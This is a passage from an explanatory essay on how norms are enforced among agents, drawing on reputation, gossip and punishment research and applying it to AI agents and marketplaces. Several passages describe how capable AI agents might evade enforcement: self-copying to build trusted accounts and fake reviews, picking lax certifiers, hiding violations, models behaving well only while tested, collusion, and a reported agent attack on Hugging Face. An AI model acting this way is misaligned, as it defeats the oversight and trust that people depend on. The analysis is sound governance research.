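Agents may have to learn how to punish as well as how to behave. Köster, Hadfield-Menell and colleagues (2020), in *Silly rules improve the capacity of agents to learn stable enforcement*, studied this in a simple video game where eight AI players at a time collected berries of 24 colours. One colour was poisonous, but the poison took effect only 100 steps later, so it was hard to work out which berry had poisoned them.

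In some groups, eating the poisonous berry was taboo. If a player ate one, the others saw it change colour and could fire a "punishing beam" at that player. The table lists the points for each event.

| Event | Player who acts | Player who is hit |
|---|---|---|
| Eats a berry | +4 | |
| Eats a berry once poisoned | +1 | |
| Hits a player who broke a taboo | +15 | −35 |
| Hits a player who did not | −20 | −35 |

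Other groups had a second taboo, against a harmless berry. This "silly rule" wasted points, because players lost 35 for eating the berry, but it also gave them more practice at punishing offenders. Groups with both taboos learned to avoid the poison better than groups with only the useful one, and eventually broke fewer taboos in total despite having twice as many. Some groups with only the useful taboo relapsed into punishing the innocent, but groups with both did not. Groups with no taboo never learned to avoid the poison.

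The extra rule raised the group's total score only in the middle of training, when the benefit of avoiding poison outweighed the harm from the additional punishment. The experiment also left out much of what makes enforcement hard. The programmers chose the taboos, every offender was visible, and all the players had the same beam for punishing others. Punishers also earned a bounty of 15 points, so nobody had a reason to leave punishment to others.

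Still, the idea could be useful to designers. They might require every agent to end its messages with a particular code and expect other agents to ignore any message that lacks it. If agents began accepting messages without the code, people would learn that enforcement was failing before anything important depended on it.

### Comparing designs

In *A Science of Cooperation Infrastructure*, a post for the Cooperative AI Foundation, Emanuel Tewolde argues for choosing between the many possible schemes by testing them against one another under the same conditions. Whoever runs a marketplace for AI agents can't control the agents' goals or assume that every developer has taught them to be kind, so the marketplace needs rules under which selfish agents do best by cooperating.

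Tewolde and his colleagues compare repeated dealings, reputation, contracts and mediators that choose for the players. Contracts change the payoffs much as they do in Salib and Goldstein's model, but here the players propose and vote on the payments.

The researchers proved that each of the four mechanisms can sustain cooperation in a wide range of games. If a game has a stable outcome, where no player gains by changing course alone, and another outcome that every player prefers, any of the four can make the preferred outcome stable too. But the proof does not show that real agents will reach that outcome, and in the researchers' tests, language models did much better with some mechanisms than with others.

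Tewolde proposes that each mechanism should come with a "mechanism card", like the reports that AI companies publish about their models. It would state what the mechanism requires, what its designers have proved and how it has failed in tests. He lists as an open question whether cooperation would survive stronger agents without exposing weaker ones to exploitation. Agents might also use the same mechanisms to collude against everyone else.

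### Keeping ahead of the agents

The main objection to rebuilding the mechanisms is that the builders would have to enforce them against agents that may be better than the builders at finding flaws. A registry can refuse an agent that wants to trade, but it can do little about one that breaks into computer systems. When OpenAI's agents attacked the AI company Hugging Face in July 2026, investigators traced them to OpenAI. Hadfield, Hendrycks and Wu warn that future attackers could be harder to trace, and that agents shut out of banks could turn to cryptocurrency, where nobody has to check who they are.

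The people who certify agents can fail too. Chan and colleagues cite TRUSTe, a company that certified websites' privacy policies, often without checking them. One study found that sites with its seal were less trustworthy than sites without it. A deceptive agent would likewise have good reason to choose the least strict certifier.

Even a known flaw can take years to fix. The system that directs traffic between internet networks does not verify the routes that networks announce. In 2008 a Pakistani provider tried to block YouTube within the country and accidentally took it down worldwide. A safer version exists, but it has spread slowly, partly because switching brings little benefit until enough others switch.

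The task is demanding because a single missed flaw could let an agent escape. If a scheme has 100 such flaws and its builders have a 99% chance of finding and fixing each one, they have only a 37% chance of fixing them all.

Proponents reply that enforcers can use capable AI too. Chan and colleagues note that language models can already help find security flaws in real software, and expect that AI may eventually notice an agent's misconduct better than people do. If AI raised the chance of fixing each flaw to 99.9%, the chance of fixing all 100 would rise to about 90%. Defenders can also search for flaws before they open the scheme to anyone. Hadfield proposes that governments keep regulation up to date by setting the required results and licensing competing private firms to work out the tests. AI companies would choose which firm tested them, so governments would have to withdraw licences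 from lax firms to avoid another TRUSTe.

An AI enforcer must itself be trustworthy, so Byrnes's problem of the burglar who installs the alarm applies here too. It also costs money to run, and Chan and colleagues point out that more capable monitors cost more, while cheaper ones may miss more. A platform that buys the cheaper monitor keeps the savings, but much of the harm may fall on people elsewhere, so AI enforcement could also have second-order free riders.

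## Whether violations are seen and reported truthfully

Sanctions and lost cooperation deter a violation only if others find out about it and blame the right agent. For that to happen, somebody has to notice the violation, understand what they saw and report it honestly, and listeners have to connect the report to the agent when they next meet it. If each of these four steps succeeds 90% of the time, the chance that all four succeed, which is p in the deterrence condition, is only about 66%.

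Early models of reputation assumed that everyone shared the same opinion of each person. Researchers have since dropped this assumption and found that a community can watch its members closely and still disagree about who the cheats are.

### How observers turn acts into reputations

Image scoring, which Nowak and Sigmund introduced in 1998, counts only whether a player helped, so refusing to help lowers a player's score even if the other player is a cheat.

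Suppose Ana meets Ben, who never helps anyone. As before, helping takes 1 point from the helper and gives the recipient 3. If Ana refuses, she saves 1 point, but her image score falls and the next person may deny her help worth 3. She may do better by helping a known cheat, and if everyone reasons as she does, cheats will keep getting help. *Social norms and group-bounded indirect reciprocity* also describes later studies in which image scoring could not keep cooperation stable once players sometimes failed to give help they had intended to give.

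Hisashi Ohtsuki and Yoh Iwasa looked for better rules in two papers published in 2004 and 2006. They let observers consider whether the donor helped and whether the donor and recipient each had a good reputation. This gives eight situations, and a rule can label the donor good or bad in each, so there are 2⁸, or 256, possible rules. Combined with 16 ways of deciding whom to help, they make 4,096 possible strategies. Ohtsuki and Iwasa found eight that keep cooperation stable despite occasional mistakes, and theorists call them the "leading eight". The table shows the rules these strategies use to judge the donor.

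| Donor and recipient | Donor helps | Donor refuses |
|---|---|---|
| Good donor, good recipient | Good | Bad |
| Bad donor, good recipient | Good | Bad |
| Good donor, bad recipient | Rules differ | Good |
| Bad donor, bad recipient | Rules differ | Rules differ |

The rules agree on five situations and differ on three, which is why there are eight of them (2 × 2 × 2). Under all eight, Ana keeps her good name when she refuses Ben, and Ben can regain his by helping someone in good standing. The rules differ in how strictly they judge dealings with cheats. Under "simple standing", the only bad act is refusing to help a good person, while under "stern judging", helping a bad person is also bad.

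Real people seem to follow these rules only partly. In an experiment reported in *Scarce and directly beneficial reputations support cooperation* (Samu, Számadó and Takács, 2020), participants rated one another from 0 to 100 after seeing how they played a Prisoner's Dilemma. Well-rated players who refused to cooperate with a badly rated partner generally kept a good rating, but it fell somewhat, as it would under image scoring. Badly rated players who cooperated with a well-rated partner improved their rating without fully restoring it. So people who punish by withholding help may still lose a little reputation.

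### How one mistake divides three people

The leading eight social norms sustain cooperation when everyone shares the same opinions of others. *Exact conditions for evolutionary stability in indirect reciprocity under noise* extends this result by describing all the norms that are stable under shared opinions, allowing for several types of error. The result can fail when people keep their own records.

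Imagine that Ana, Ben and Cleo all follow stern judging and start with a good opinion of one another. Ben helps Cleo, but Ana mistakenly thinks he refused. When Ben next asks Ana for help, she turns him down, as the rule requires. Later, Cleo follows the same rule and turns Ana down for refusing Ben.

| What happens | Ana's opinion | Ben's opinion | Cleo's opinion |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ben helps Cleo, but Ana thinks he refused | Ben is bad | Ben is good | Ben is good |
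| Ana refuses to help Ben | Ana is good | Ana is bad | Ana is bad |
| Cleo refuses to help Ana | Cleo is bad | Cleo is good | Cleo is good |

Nobody has broken the norm as they understood it, yet Ana now regards Ben and Cleo as cheats, and they regard her as one. More accurate observation does not help under stern judging. When Ana correctly sees Ben help Cleo again, she still condemns him, because she thinks both are bad and the rule condemns a bad person for helping another bad person. Under simple standing, she would count the same act as good and start helping Ben again, and the quarrel would end.

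Hilbe, Schmid and colleagues (2018), in *Indirect reciprocity with private, noisy, and incomplete information*, tested all eight rules under such conditions. In their simulations, each bystander had a 90% chance of seeing any given act and misread it 5% of the time. Each of the 50 players either followed the rule being tested, helped everyone, or helped nobody, and players tended to copy those who earned more. Help gained the recipient five times what the helper lost. The table shows the long-run share of each strategy for the five rules that have common names.

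| Rule | Follow the rule | Help everyone | Help nobody |
|---|---|---|---|
| Consistent standing | 89.1% | 0.3% | 10.6% |
| Judging | 50.0% | 0.0% | 50.0% |
| Staying | 24.4% | 5.5% | 70.1% |
| Simple standing | 0.5% | 0.1% | 99.4% |
| Stern judging | 0.0% | 0.0% | 100.0% |

One of the three unnamed rules did about as well as the staying rule, and the other two almost disappeared. The 50% figure for the judging rule is misleading, because its followers came to see everyone as bad and so helped nobody either.

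Stern judging failed because its followers' opinions became random, so they could no longer tell cheats from anyone else. Simple standing avoids the permanent quarrel in the example, but it lets bad people earn a good name by refusing to help one another, which cheats do all the time. This becomes easier as the number of cheats grows. In a population with equal numbers of rule-followers, unconditional helpers and cheats, the followers of simple standing had a good opinion of cheats 31% of the time.

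Consistent standing closes this loophole, because a bad person has to help to become good, even when the recipient is also bad. But even when all players followed it and saw every act, they helped less than 70% of the time once they misread more than 5% of acts. Disagreements faded so slowly that players made new mistakes before they had settled the old ones.

This means that p in the deterrence condition can be low even when violations are visible. An agent that everyone watches may still escape a bad reputation if observers misread its acts or disagree about its victims. It may also get a bad reputation while keeping the norm. If good and bad conduct lead to the same reputation, reputation gives the agent no reason to behave well.

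These failures occur partly because the players are simple. They rate everyone as either good or bad, and they never talk to each other. Schmid, Ekbatani and colleagues (2023), in *Quantitative assessment can stabilize indirect reciprocity under imperfect information*, found that graded scores can help, presumably because one misread act then does little damage to a long good record. Hilbe and colleagues suggest that norms which fail when opinions are private might work if people discussed what they saw.

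### What gossip adds

In the example, Cleo could have told Ana that Ben did help her. Gossip can pass on facts that a listener missed, and it can also make people's opinions agree. If two people each misread 5% of acts, they will disagree about 9.5% of them. If they then talk and one adopts the other's opinion 80% of the time, they will disagree about only 1.9%.

They are still wrong as often as before. To become more accurate, they have to compare separate observations. If three people observe an event independently, each with a 5% chance of being wrong, their majority view is wrong about 0.7% of the time. If all three heard the story from one such observer, they are wrong 5% of the time and probably more confident.

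Kawakatsu, Kessinger and Plotkin (2024), in *A mechanistic model of gossip, reputations, and cooperation*, calculated how much gossip a population needs before its members agree enough about one another's reputations for cooperation to be stable. The amount depends on how much help benefits the recipient relative to what the helper gives up, the rule people use to judge one another, and how often they make mistakes. Biased gossip can make cooperation easier or harder, depending on the direction and size of the bias.

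Gossip strongly affects real people, and it can override good evidence as well as replace missing evidence. Ralf Sommerfeld and colleagues (2007) had participants play a giving game in which they could read other players' comments about a potential recipient. People gave more readily after positive comments. The comments influenced them even when they could see the recipient's actual record.

Wu, Balliet and Van Lange (2016), in *Gossip Versus Punishment*, compared gossip with peer punishment. They recruited 265 Americans online to play four rounds of a public goods game in groups of four, with new partners each round. Everyone received 10 points per round, and the researchers doubled the contributions and split them equally among the group. Some participants could send notes about group members to those members' next partners. One note described a person who had given half as "Probably kind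 of a jerk". Other participants could spend 1 point to take 3 from another member, some could do both, and some could do neither.

| | Not available | Available |
|---|---|---|
| **Gossip** | | |
| Average contribution, out of 10 | 6.4 | 7.4 |
| Total earnings over four rounds | 55.9 | 64.3 |
| **Punishment** | | |
| Average contribution, out of 10 | 6.6 | 7.2 |
| Total earnings over four rounds | 65.0 | 55.2 |

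Each participant would have earned 40 points if nobody had contributed and 80 if everyone had contributed everything. Compared with groups that could neither gossip nor punish, gossip alone raised contributions by 0.38 standard deviations, a small to moderate effect, and punishment alone raised them by 0.17, a small effect. The overall effect of gossip on contributions narrowly missed the usual threshold for statistical significance, and the overall effect of punishment fell well short of it. The effects on earnings were much clearer. Gossip raised earnings, while punishment lowered them because both the punisher and the punished lost points.

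Participants then played a game with new partners in which they could neither gossip nor punish. They could send points to a partner, the researchers tripled the amount, and the partner decided how much to return. Those who had earlier been able to gossip sent 7.9 of their 10 points and returned 40% of what they received, compared with 6.4 points and 32% for the others. This might be the beginning of an internalised norm, but two further rounds are too few to tell.

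The comparison favoured gossip in some ways. Notes were free, and punishment had only four rounds to work, though it did seem to raise contributions in the last two. Note writers also had little reason to lie, because they would not meet the same people again. But gossip deters violations only if listeners can act on it, and participants could not refuse to play with someone who had a bad reputation. Earlier research had found gossip more effective when they could. *Evolution of gossip-based indirect reciprocity on a bipartite network* describes a similar pattern in simulations, where plentiful gossip led to full cooperation in large groups but cooperation fell sharply as players lost the freedom to choose partners.

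Outside an experiment, gossiping takes time and carries some risk. *Honesty and dishonesty in gossip strategies* points out that gossip is a low-effort way to punish, but the target may learn who talked. In *Explaining the evolution of gossip*, Xinyue Pan and colleagues (2024) offer an explanation for why people still gossip instead of only listening. In their simulations, people treated known gossipers better to protect their own reputations, and this advantage helped gossiping spread. The explanation assumes that people care what gossipers say about them, so an agent that does not need a good reputation has no such reason to treat gossipers well.

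### False gossip and what limits it

A gossiper can also lie to ruin a rival or protect a friend. Samu and colleagues cite a model in which cooperation collapses once players can send dishonest messages whenever it suits them. They also cite experiments in which people roll a die in private and report the result for money. The participants lied less than they would have if they cared only about the payment.

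Their own experiment gave some participants a reason to lie. After five rounds without communication, players could send happy, neutral or sad faces about others they had seen play. Players in some groups could give everyone a high rating, while those in other groups had a fixed number of points to distribute, so giving one player more left less for the rest. The researchers also varied whether a good rating earned money.

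The faces mostly matched what players had done, and cooperators received far more happy ones. Players sent only about half of the messages they could have sent. But when ratings were both scarce and worth money, players sent more negative messages about those with high ratings, apparently to lower competitors' ratings. Only these groups showed a clear rise in cooperation when gossip began, from 21.1% to 32.9%, and it soon faded. Competition for reputation therefore seems to encourage both cooperation and slander.

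Listeners have some defences against false gossip. Giardini and colleagues use the term "epistemic vigilance" for people's habit of discounting claims from those who might want to manipulate them. Takács and colleagues cite evidence that people trust a story more when it comes from several independent sources, and that they consider how the gossiper and the target get on. *Evaluating mechanisms that could support credible reputations and cooperation* examines such cross-checking and social bonds between gossipers as possible safeguards.

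Cross-checking makes accusations more reliable but lets more violations go unpunished. Suppose 10 people in a group of 100 are cheats. Each gossiper accuses 80% of the cheats and, through malice or error, 10% of the innocent. That makes 8 true accusations and 9 false ones, so a listener who believes a single gossiper is wrong more often than right. If the listener waits for two independent gossipers to agree, about 6.4 true accusations and 0.9 false ones remain, so about 88% are correct. But the share of cheats who get a bad name falls from 80% to 64%.

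The second gossiper has to be independent, though. Someone who controls several accounts can produce as many matching accusations as a listener asks for, and AI agents could write them easily.

Flooding a community with rumours, even obviously false ones, can protect a cheat by making people stop listening to true ones. *A unified framework of direct and indirect reciprocity* (Schmid, Chatterjee and colleagues, 2021) describes two earlier studies that simulated players who could fake their own reputations or misrepresent those of others. When information from others became unreliable, players tended to ignore it. They could then judge only partners they had dealt with themselves, so a cheat could exploit each new partner once.

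### The price of a new name

An accurate record is also useless if an agent can escape it by changing its identity, which online can be as easy as opening another account. In the donation game, two players who help each other each earn 2 points per round. A cheat who receives help and gives none earns 3, and it can do so every round if it can return under a new name and strangers treat it as well as anyone else.

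Eric Friedman and Paul Resnick analysed this problem in *The Social Cost of Cheap Pseudonyms* (2001). Their solution is for newcomers to accept poor treatment, or "dues", until they have built up a record. For example, a newcomer might have to help an established member in the first round and get nothing back, losing 1 point. A cheat that changes its name after every theft then alternates between losing 1 point and gaining 3, averaging 1 per round, while an honest member earns 2.

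An established member who cheats gains 1 point now and loses 3 in the next round, when it has to pay dues again. Cheating is unprofitable if the chance of another round is above one third, the same threshold as for tit-for-tat.

Honest newcomers must also help an established member in their first round without being helped in return, since nobody can tell them from returning cheats. Each first round therefore produces 2 points in total instead of 4. Friedman and Resnick proved that when people can change names freely and sometimes make mistakes, no stable arrangement can achieve much more cooperation than this one, in which members distrust newcomers. An entry fee would allow members to trust newcomers immediately, but it would keep out those who could not afford it. Friedman and Resnick also proposed giving each person a single free pseudonym that they could not replace, using encryption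 to keep the person's identity secret.

Dues that can be met by waiting are less effective against an agent that can copy itself. Suppose a marketplace allows large orders only after a year of good conduct. A human trader who cheats and opens a new account must wait another year. An AI agent could open a new account every month and have a copy run each one honestly. After the first year, it would have a newly trusted account to cheat with every month. Copies could also give one another good reviews, and Takács and colleagues note that people already buy fake reputations. Dues that consist of real help or money are harder to get around, because the agent has to provide them again for every account.

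If a registry can link the copies of an agent, copying may make violations easier to find. A thousand copies leave a thousand times as much evidence of how the agent behaves, and every customer can learn from one customer's bad experience. People aren't exposed in this way, because one person's record reveals little about another's. So copying raises p if others treat the copies as one agent and lowers it if they treat each copy as a stranger.

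### AI agents as observers

AI systems may also watch and judge others. Pires and Santos (2025), in *Artificial Agents Mitigate the Punishment Dilemma of Indirect Reciprocity*, model a population of 100 people with private opinions who sometimes interact with an artificial agent. The "punishment dilemma" is Ana's problem, in which a refusal that the donor considers justified looks like cheating to people with a different opinion of the recipient. The agent follows a fixed strategy of helping only those it considers good. Copies of it may run in many places at once, but they all share one set of opinions. In line with research on how people judge machines, the simulated people judge the agent only by what it does, not by whom it refuses.

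Without the agent, people hardly cooperated under three of the four rules in the study, including simple standing and stern judging. Under simple standing, even a small share of encounters with the agent led to very high cooperation. Under stern judging, people needed to meet it more often before cooperation jumped from almost zero to almost universal. The agent could identify cheats more reliably because it dealt with many people directly, and how it treated those people helped others tell cheats from cooperators. An agent that helped everyone did not increase cooperation, and under simple standing it reduced it.

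Once the agent was common enough, most people helped everyone and left the agent to refuse cheats. This is efficient while the agent judges well, but if it failed, few people would still be withholding help from cheats. Copies of the agent also make the same mistakes, so nobody can catch one copy's error by asking another. Pires and Santos fix the agent's strategy in advance and do not consider whether the agent might favour its owner. They also represent people with equations, so we don't yet know whether real people would respond the same way.

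In Wu and Silva's *Gossip Agents* (2026), AI programs that learn by trial and error observe one another and share their opinions of each other with programs within a certain distance, which the experiments vary. In one game, ten programs collect apples, which stop growing back in any area the programs strip bare, and can temporarily remove one another from play. Without reputations, they exhausted the apples and collected about 50 each, compared with more than 110 with reputations. They collected the most when every program shared opinions with all the others.

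Wider gossip also made programs more likely to direct punishment at those with bad reputations. But it made the results less equal. Wu and Silva suggest that a program with a bad reputation throughout the population faced repeated removals and had little chance to recover. In a second game, a Prisoner's Dilemma with 15 players in changing groups of five, the reach of gossip made little difference, because each program saw four others directly in every round and soon knew most of the population without it. Gossip therefore raises p most when there is little direct observation.

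The programs' good behaviour is less impressive because they received points for having a good reputation, on top of what they earned in the game. In the Prisoner's Dilemma, refusing to cooperate gained 1 point per round, while the difference between the best and worst reputation was worth 2. The programs therefore had a reason to protect their reputations even if nobody ever treated them differently. They also always reported their opinions truthfully, an assumption that would fail with a capable liar.

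### Hiding against looking

Greater ability makes an agent's violations less likely to be seen and reported truthfully when the agent can choose who sees its acts or control what they learn. A skilled agent can act where there are no witnesses, make a theft look like an accident, discredit those who report it, or return under another name. Some frontier AI models can tell a test from real use, so they could behave well only while testers are watching.

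Adding observers can partly make up for an agent's ability to hide violations. If ten people each have a 10% chance of noticing a violation, independently of one another, there is a 65% chance that at least one of them will. An agent that halves each person's chance reduces this to 40%, but ten more observers would bring it back to 64%. This works only if the observers have different blind spots. Twenty copies of one monitoring program may all miss the same trick, in which case adding more copies would not help.

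Someone also has to trace the violation to the agent. In the earlier example, a violation gained 10 and discovery brought losses of 30, so p had to be at least one third to deter it. If observers notice 65% of violations but trace only 30% of those to the right agent, p is about 20%, and the violation is worth the risk. Doubling the observers could raise p to at most 30%, but tracing 60% of the violations they already notice would raise it to 39%. A group that already watches closely may gain more from reliable names and shared records than from more cameras.

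The chance of catching an agent also depends on how often it has to break the norm. If it has a 5% chance of being identified each time, a fraud that takes 20 separate thefts gives it a 64% chance of being identified at least once. An agent that can get everything it wants from a single violation has only a 5% chance of being identified.

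## Whether the weaker can punish the stronger

Identifying an offender deters it only if someone can then punish it. The sanction, s in the deterrence condition, depends on what punishers can do to the target and what the target can do in return. Most punishment experiments gave all participants equal power, so they show how well punishment works among equals.

### Punishment among equals

In the best-known experiments, by the economists Ernst Fehr and Simon Gächter, people played a public goods game in groups of four. Each person began a round with 20 money units, and every unit anyone contributed paid 0.4 units to each of the four. If all of them contributed everything, each finished with 32 units. If one contributed nothing and the other three contributed everything, the free rider finished with 44 units and the others with 24 each.

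Participants then saw what the others had contributed and could pay to punish them. Each unit a punisher spent took 3 from the target. A free rider gained 12 extra units, so the other three could cancel that gain by spending 4 units in total.

In one version, the experimenters formed new groups after every round so that nobody met the same person twice, but people still punished. *Punish or perish* (Sigmund, 2007) describes six rounds without punishment followed by six with it. Average contributions started at slightly more than half of the money without punishment and then declined, while with punishment they started close to 60% and rose quickly. *Cooperation and Punishment in Public Goods Experiments* (Fehr and Gächter, 1999) reports an earlier experiment that also tested groups that stayed together. In those groups, 82.5% of participants contributed everything in the last round. The further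 a free rider fell below the group's standard, the more heavily the others punished.

Incomes did not rise with contributions, and Sigmund points out that people usually earned less in the rounds with punishment. He expects this to improve once nearly everyone contributes and the threat of punishment alone is enough, but that can take many rounds. Expressing disapproval is free, but it seems to sustain cooperation less effectively than costly punishment over the long term (*Expressed Disapproval Does Not Sustain Long-Term Cooperation as Effectively as Costly Punishment*).

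How much punishers lose by punishing also matters. *Cultural evolution in the laboratory* describes an experiment in which successive generations of participants played in groups of ten. Contributions stayed high when punishing cost 1 cent, but had fallen to a fairly low level after nine generations when it cost 5 cents. A strong target can make its punishers lose more by retaliating against them.

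### Retaliation

The free riders in Fehr and Gächter's experiments could not take revenge, but Nikos Nikiforakis (2008) ran a public goods game that allowed it. Contributors became less willing to punish, and cooperation broke down. About a quarter of all punishments drew retaliation, and groups ended up with less money than groups that could not punish.

Punishing a stronger target is riskier even if it retaliates no more often, because it can do more damage when it does. Suppose a punisher gives up 2 units to punish and has a one in four chance of losing 6 more to retaliation. Its expected loss is 2 + 0.25 × 6, or 3.5 units. If the target can take 60 units, the expected loss rises to 17, which few people would accept to correct someone else's free riding.

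Retaliation also makes it harder to tell enforcement from a feud. The first punisher thinks the matter is over, the target thinks it has a wrong to avenge, and onlookers may not know who started it.

### Punishing the wrong people

Benedikt Herrmann, Christian Thöni and Simon Gächter (2008) ran the same public goods game with 16 groups of participants around the world. Participants had the usual 20 units, and each unit spent on punishment again took 3 from the person punished, according to *Antisocial punishment in two social dilemmas*. In some places people punished almost only free riders, but in others they punished generous contributors just as heavily, and in some of those places this removed the benefit of punishment. This "antisocial punishment" was more common in countries with a weak rule of law and weak norms against things like tax evasion.

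One motive may be revenge on the people most likely to have punished earlier free riding. Another is rivalry. Dasgupta and Musolesi (2023), in *Investigating the Impact of Direct Punishment on the Emergence of Cooperation*, point out that when people choose partners by reputation, someone can become more attractive by damaging a competitor. A strong agent could do this at little risk.

Even well-aimed punishment may enforce a useless or harmful norm. The classic proof is Boyd and Richerson's (1992) *Punishment allows the evolution of cooperation (or anything else) in sizable groups*, which showed that punishment can stabilise any burdensome behaviour, whether or not it benefits the group, if people also punish those who fail to punish.

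Suppose a village expects everyone to spend 5 coins a week on a ceremony that nobody enjoys. Anyone who stays away loses 8 coins in punishment. Helping to punish an absentee costs 2 coins, and anyone who refuses to help also loses 8. Staying away saves 5 coins but loses 8, and refusing to punish saves 2 but loses 8, so nobody gains by being the first to change. While everyone attends, there is nobody to punish, so the system costs almost nothing beyond the ceremony itself. The calculation would be the same if the 5 coins paid for something useful, such as a flood barrier.

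The proof depends on people punishing those who don't punish, and Sigmund reports that experiments had found no evidence that they do. Without this second layer of punishment, punishing is harder to sustain. Henrich and Boyd (2001) explain that if people punish only because it benefits them personally, punishers can become only moderately common, because second-order free riders exploit them.

Still, people in laboratory experiments enforce wasteful norms. *Peer punishment promotes enforcement of bad social norms* describes a four-player game in which contributing gave the group no benefit and, in one version, lost it money. Participants in that version contributed an average of 0.7 units per round when they could not punish each other and 3.4 when they could. High contributors did most of the punishing, and low contributors received most of it, even though contributing less left the group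 with more money.

So a group that can punish a highly capable agent will not necessarily punish the right conduct. The proof also implies that an agent with enough power to punish people, including those who refuse to help it, could hold a whole population to rules that benefit only itself.

Reputation can reduce some of this waste. In an experiment that Sigmund describes, players who could both fine free riders and refuse to help them in a separate giving game used fewer fines and aimed them better. Wu and colleagues found that groups that could gossip as well as punish used punishment less than groups that could only punish, and earned about 13 points more over four rounds.

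### Players with unequal power

Strong animals often punish weaker ones without trouble. Cleaner fish eat parasites off larger fish, and sometimes work in male-female pairs. If the female cheats by biting the fish they are cleaning, the male, who is larger than she is, punishes her, and she never retaliates. Bone, Wallace and colleagues (2015) give this example in *The Effect of Power Asymmetries on Cooperation and Punishment*, which investigates whether the same is true of people.

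People are cautious about whom they confront. Bone and colleagues cite a field study of littering in which both men and women were more likely to confront a woman than a man. When asked why they would let a litterer go, people most often mentioned fear of retaliation. Participants in Molho and colleagues' diary study were similarly wary of confronting offenders with more power, and gossiped about them or avoided them instead.

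Nikiforakis, Normann and Wallace (2010) studied unequal power in a public goods game. Everyone paid the same to punish, but strong players' punishment reduced the target's earnings by more. As Bone and colleagues describe the results, strong players contributed about as much as weak ones, punished more and earned more. Punishment made low contributors give more. However, players were not told who had punished them, so nobody could retaliate, which removed one of the main advantages of being strong.

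Bone and colleagues allowed retaliation in an experiment where 120 people played a Prisoner's Dilemma in pairs for 50 rounds. Two players who cooperated earned 1 unit each. A player who defected against a cooperator earned 3, and the cooperator lost 2. If both defected, they earned nothing. After each round, either player could spend 1 unit on punishment, which took 1 unit from the partner if the punisher was weak and 4 if the punisher was strong. Players could also sit out a round.

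| Player and partner | Cooperated | Punished a defector after cooperating | Retaliated after being punished | Sat out |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Weak with weak | 70% | 25% | 0% | 12% |
| Weak with strong | 77% | 31% | 21% | 19% |
| Strong with weak | 78% | 59% | 0% | 4% |
| Strong with strong | 84% | 39% | 24% | 8% |

A weak player could not deter anyone by punishment alone, because defecting against a cooperator gained 2 units and a weak partner could take back only 1. A strong partner could take 4, but even the strong players who had cooperated punished weak defectors only 59% of the time. A weak defector could therefore expect to lose about 2.4 units to a strong cooperator, barely more than the gain.

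Punishing a defector did not make cooperation in the next round more likely in any of the four pairings. Between two strong players, it made cooperation less likely. Defectors whose partner had cooperated switched to cooperation 71% of the time if the partner did not punish them and 22% of the time if the partner did. Across all pairings, a partner's cooperation did change defectors' behaviour. They switched 48% of the time after their partner cooperated and 10% of the time after their partner defected.

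The threat of punishment may have been more useful than the punishment itself, since both weak and strong players cooperated somewhat more often (by 6 or 7 points) when they had a strong partner. No other result suggested that greater power to punish helped.

The pattern of retaliation was the opposite of what the researchers expected. Nobody retaliated against a weak punisher, but weak players struck back at strong ones in about a fifth of cases. Bone and colleagues suggest that people resent punishment that leaves the punisher better off than the target, because it looks greedy. The weak apparently do not always submit, but the whole experiment had only 107 opportunities to retaliate. The most a strong player could take in a round was 4 units, worth 24 pence, and people who risk their jobs or their lives may be less willing to strike back.

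The follow-up, *Power Asymmetries and Punishment in a Prisoner's Dilemma with Variable Cooperative Investment*, let players choose how much to cooperate. Its results were closer to the behavior of cleaner fish. Strong players punished more and targeted weak partners, while weak players were less likely to punish strong partners.

A strong player may not need to use force if it can hide what it gains. Bone and colleagues cite an experiment in which senior workers could tell junior workers to invest more, and could punish them if they refused. Junior workers disobeyed when they knew the senior was exploiting them, but were more likely to comply when they had incomplete information about the senior's earnings.

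### Coalitions against would-be dominators

Experiments with two players leave out the main advantage of the weak, their greater numbers. The anthropologist Christopher Boehm (1993) surveyed accounts of small societies, many of them foragers, whose members treated one another as equals. He concluded that they stayed equal through deliberate effort. When a skilled hunter or a respected leader began giving orders, the others criticised him, mocked him or ignored what he said. If that failed, they might move away without him or drive him out, and in extreme cases they killed him. Boehm called this a "reverse dominance hierarchy", in which the followers jointly dominate anyone who tries to dominate them.

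Polly Wiessner (2005) studied everyday punishment among the Ju/'hoansi, a people of the Kalahari in southern Africa who lived by foraging until recently. She analysed 308 conversations and counted how often people praised, criticised or punished one another. Most of the punishment was verbal, ranging from jokes and mimicry to harsh criticism. People often joined in together, which kept the risk to each of them low because an offender who lost his temper would have had to quarrel with several people at once.

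In *Evolution of Strong Reciprocity*, Bowles and Gintis cite Boehm's survey as evidence that people will punish for the good of the group even when it leaves them worse off. The survey is the best evidence that the weak can restrain the strong, and it comes from real communities where lives were at stake. But the strongest man in a camp was only somewhat stronger than the others. The survey also describes societies that had stayed equal, so it can't show how often attempts to dominate succeeded. Many societies ended up with kings, who usually had coalitions of their own.

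Boyd and colleagues modelled how such coalitions might work. Group members first signal whether they are willing to punish, and those who signal give up enough that bluffing would leave them worse off. If enough others signal, the willing members contribute to the common good and jointly punish anyone who doesn't. If too few signal, the willing members do neither and lose only what they gave up to signal.

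In the model, n people who punish together each pay

k/nᵃ

where k is what a lone punisher would pay and a measures how much numbers help. Boyd and colleagues set a to 2 and k to 1.5 times the cost of contributing. If contributing costs 1, a lone punisher pays 1.5, each of two pays about 0.38 and each of five pays 0.06. The total falls as well, from 1.5 for one punisher to 0.3 for five. Their reason is that a badly outnumbered target is unlikely to hurt any of its attackers.

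In simulated groups of 18, where contributions produced twice what they cost, punishers could survive only if they waited until at least four of them were ready to act. Natural selection favoured them only once they were fairly common, unless group members were slightly related, as they are in hunter-gatherer groups. With that relatedness, punishing could spread even when punishers were rare, and it raised the group's average payoff. If extra punishers shared the total cost of punishing without reducing it, punishers would have to be much more common for the system to be stable.

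### How many have to join

The model assumes a target no stronger than anyone else. To see what a stronger one would change, suppose that the cost to each punisher also rises in proportion to the target's strength, S, where an ordinary person has a strength of 1. Suppose a lone punisher would lose 4 against an ordinary person, and that each member of the group is willing to lose 1 to see the norm enforced. The coalition is large enough when

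4S/nᵃ ≤ 1

The table shows how many people this takes, depending on how much numbers help.

| Strength of the target | Needed if a = 2 | Needed if a = 1 |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2 | 4 |
| 4 | 4 | 16 |
| 25 | 10 | 100 |
| 100 | 20 | 400 |
| 10,000 | 200 | 40,000 |

If a is 2, a target 100 times as strong requires a coalition ten times as large, and a camp of 30 adults could restrain someone with the strength of 225 people. If a is 1, the same camp could not restrain someone with the strength of 8. If a is 0, the target can hurt every attacker as badly as it would hurt one, so each person loses 4S however many join, and no coalition is large enough even against a target of ordinary strength. A released virus or an attack on the whole power grid might work like this.

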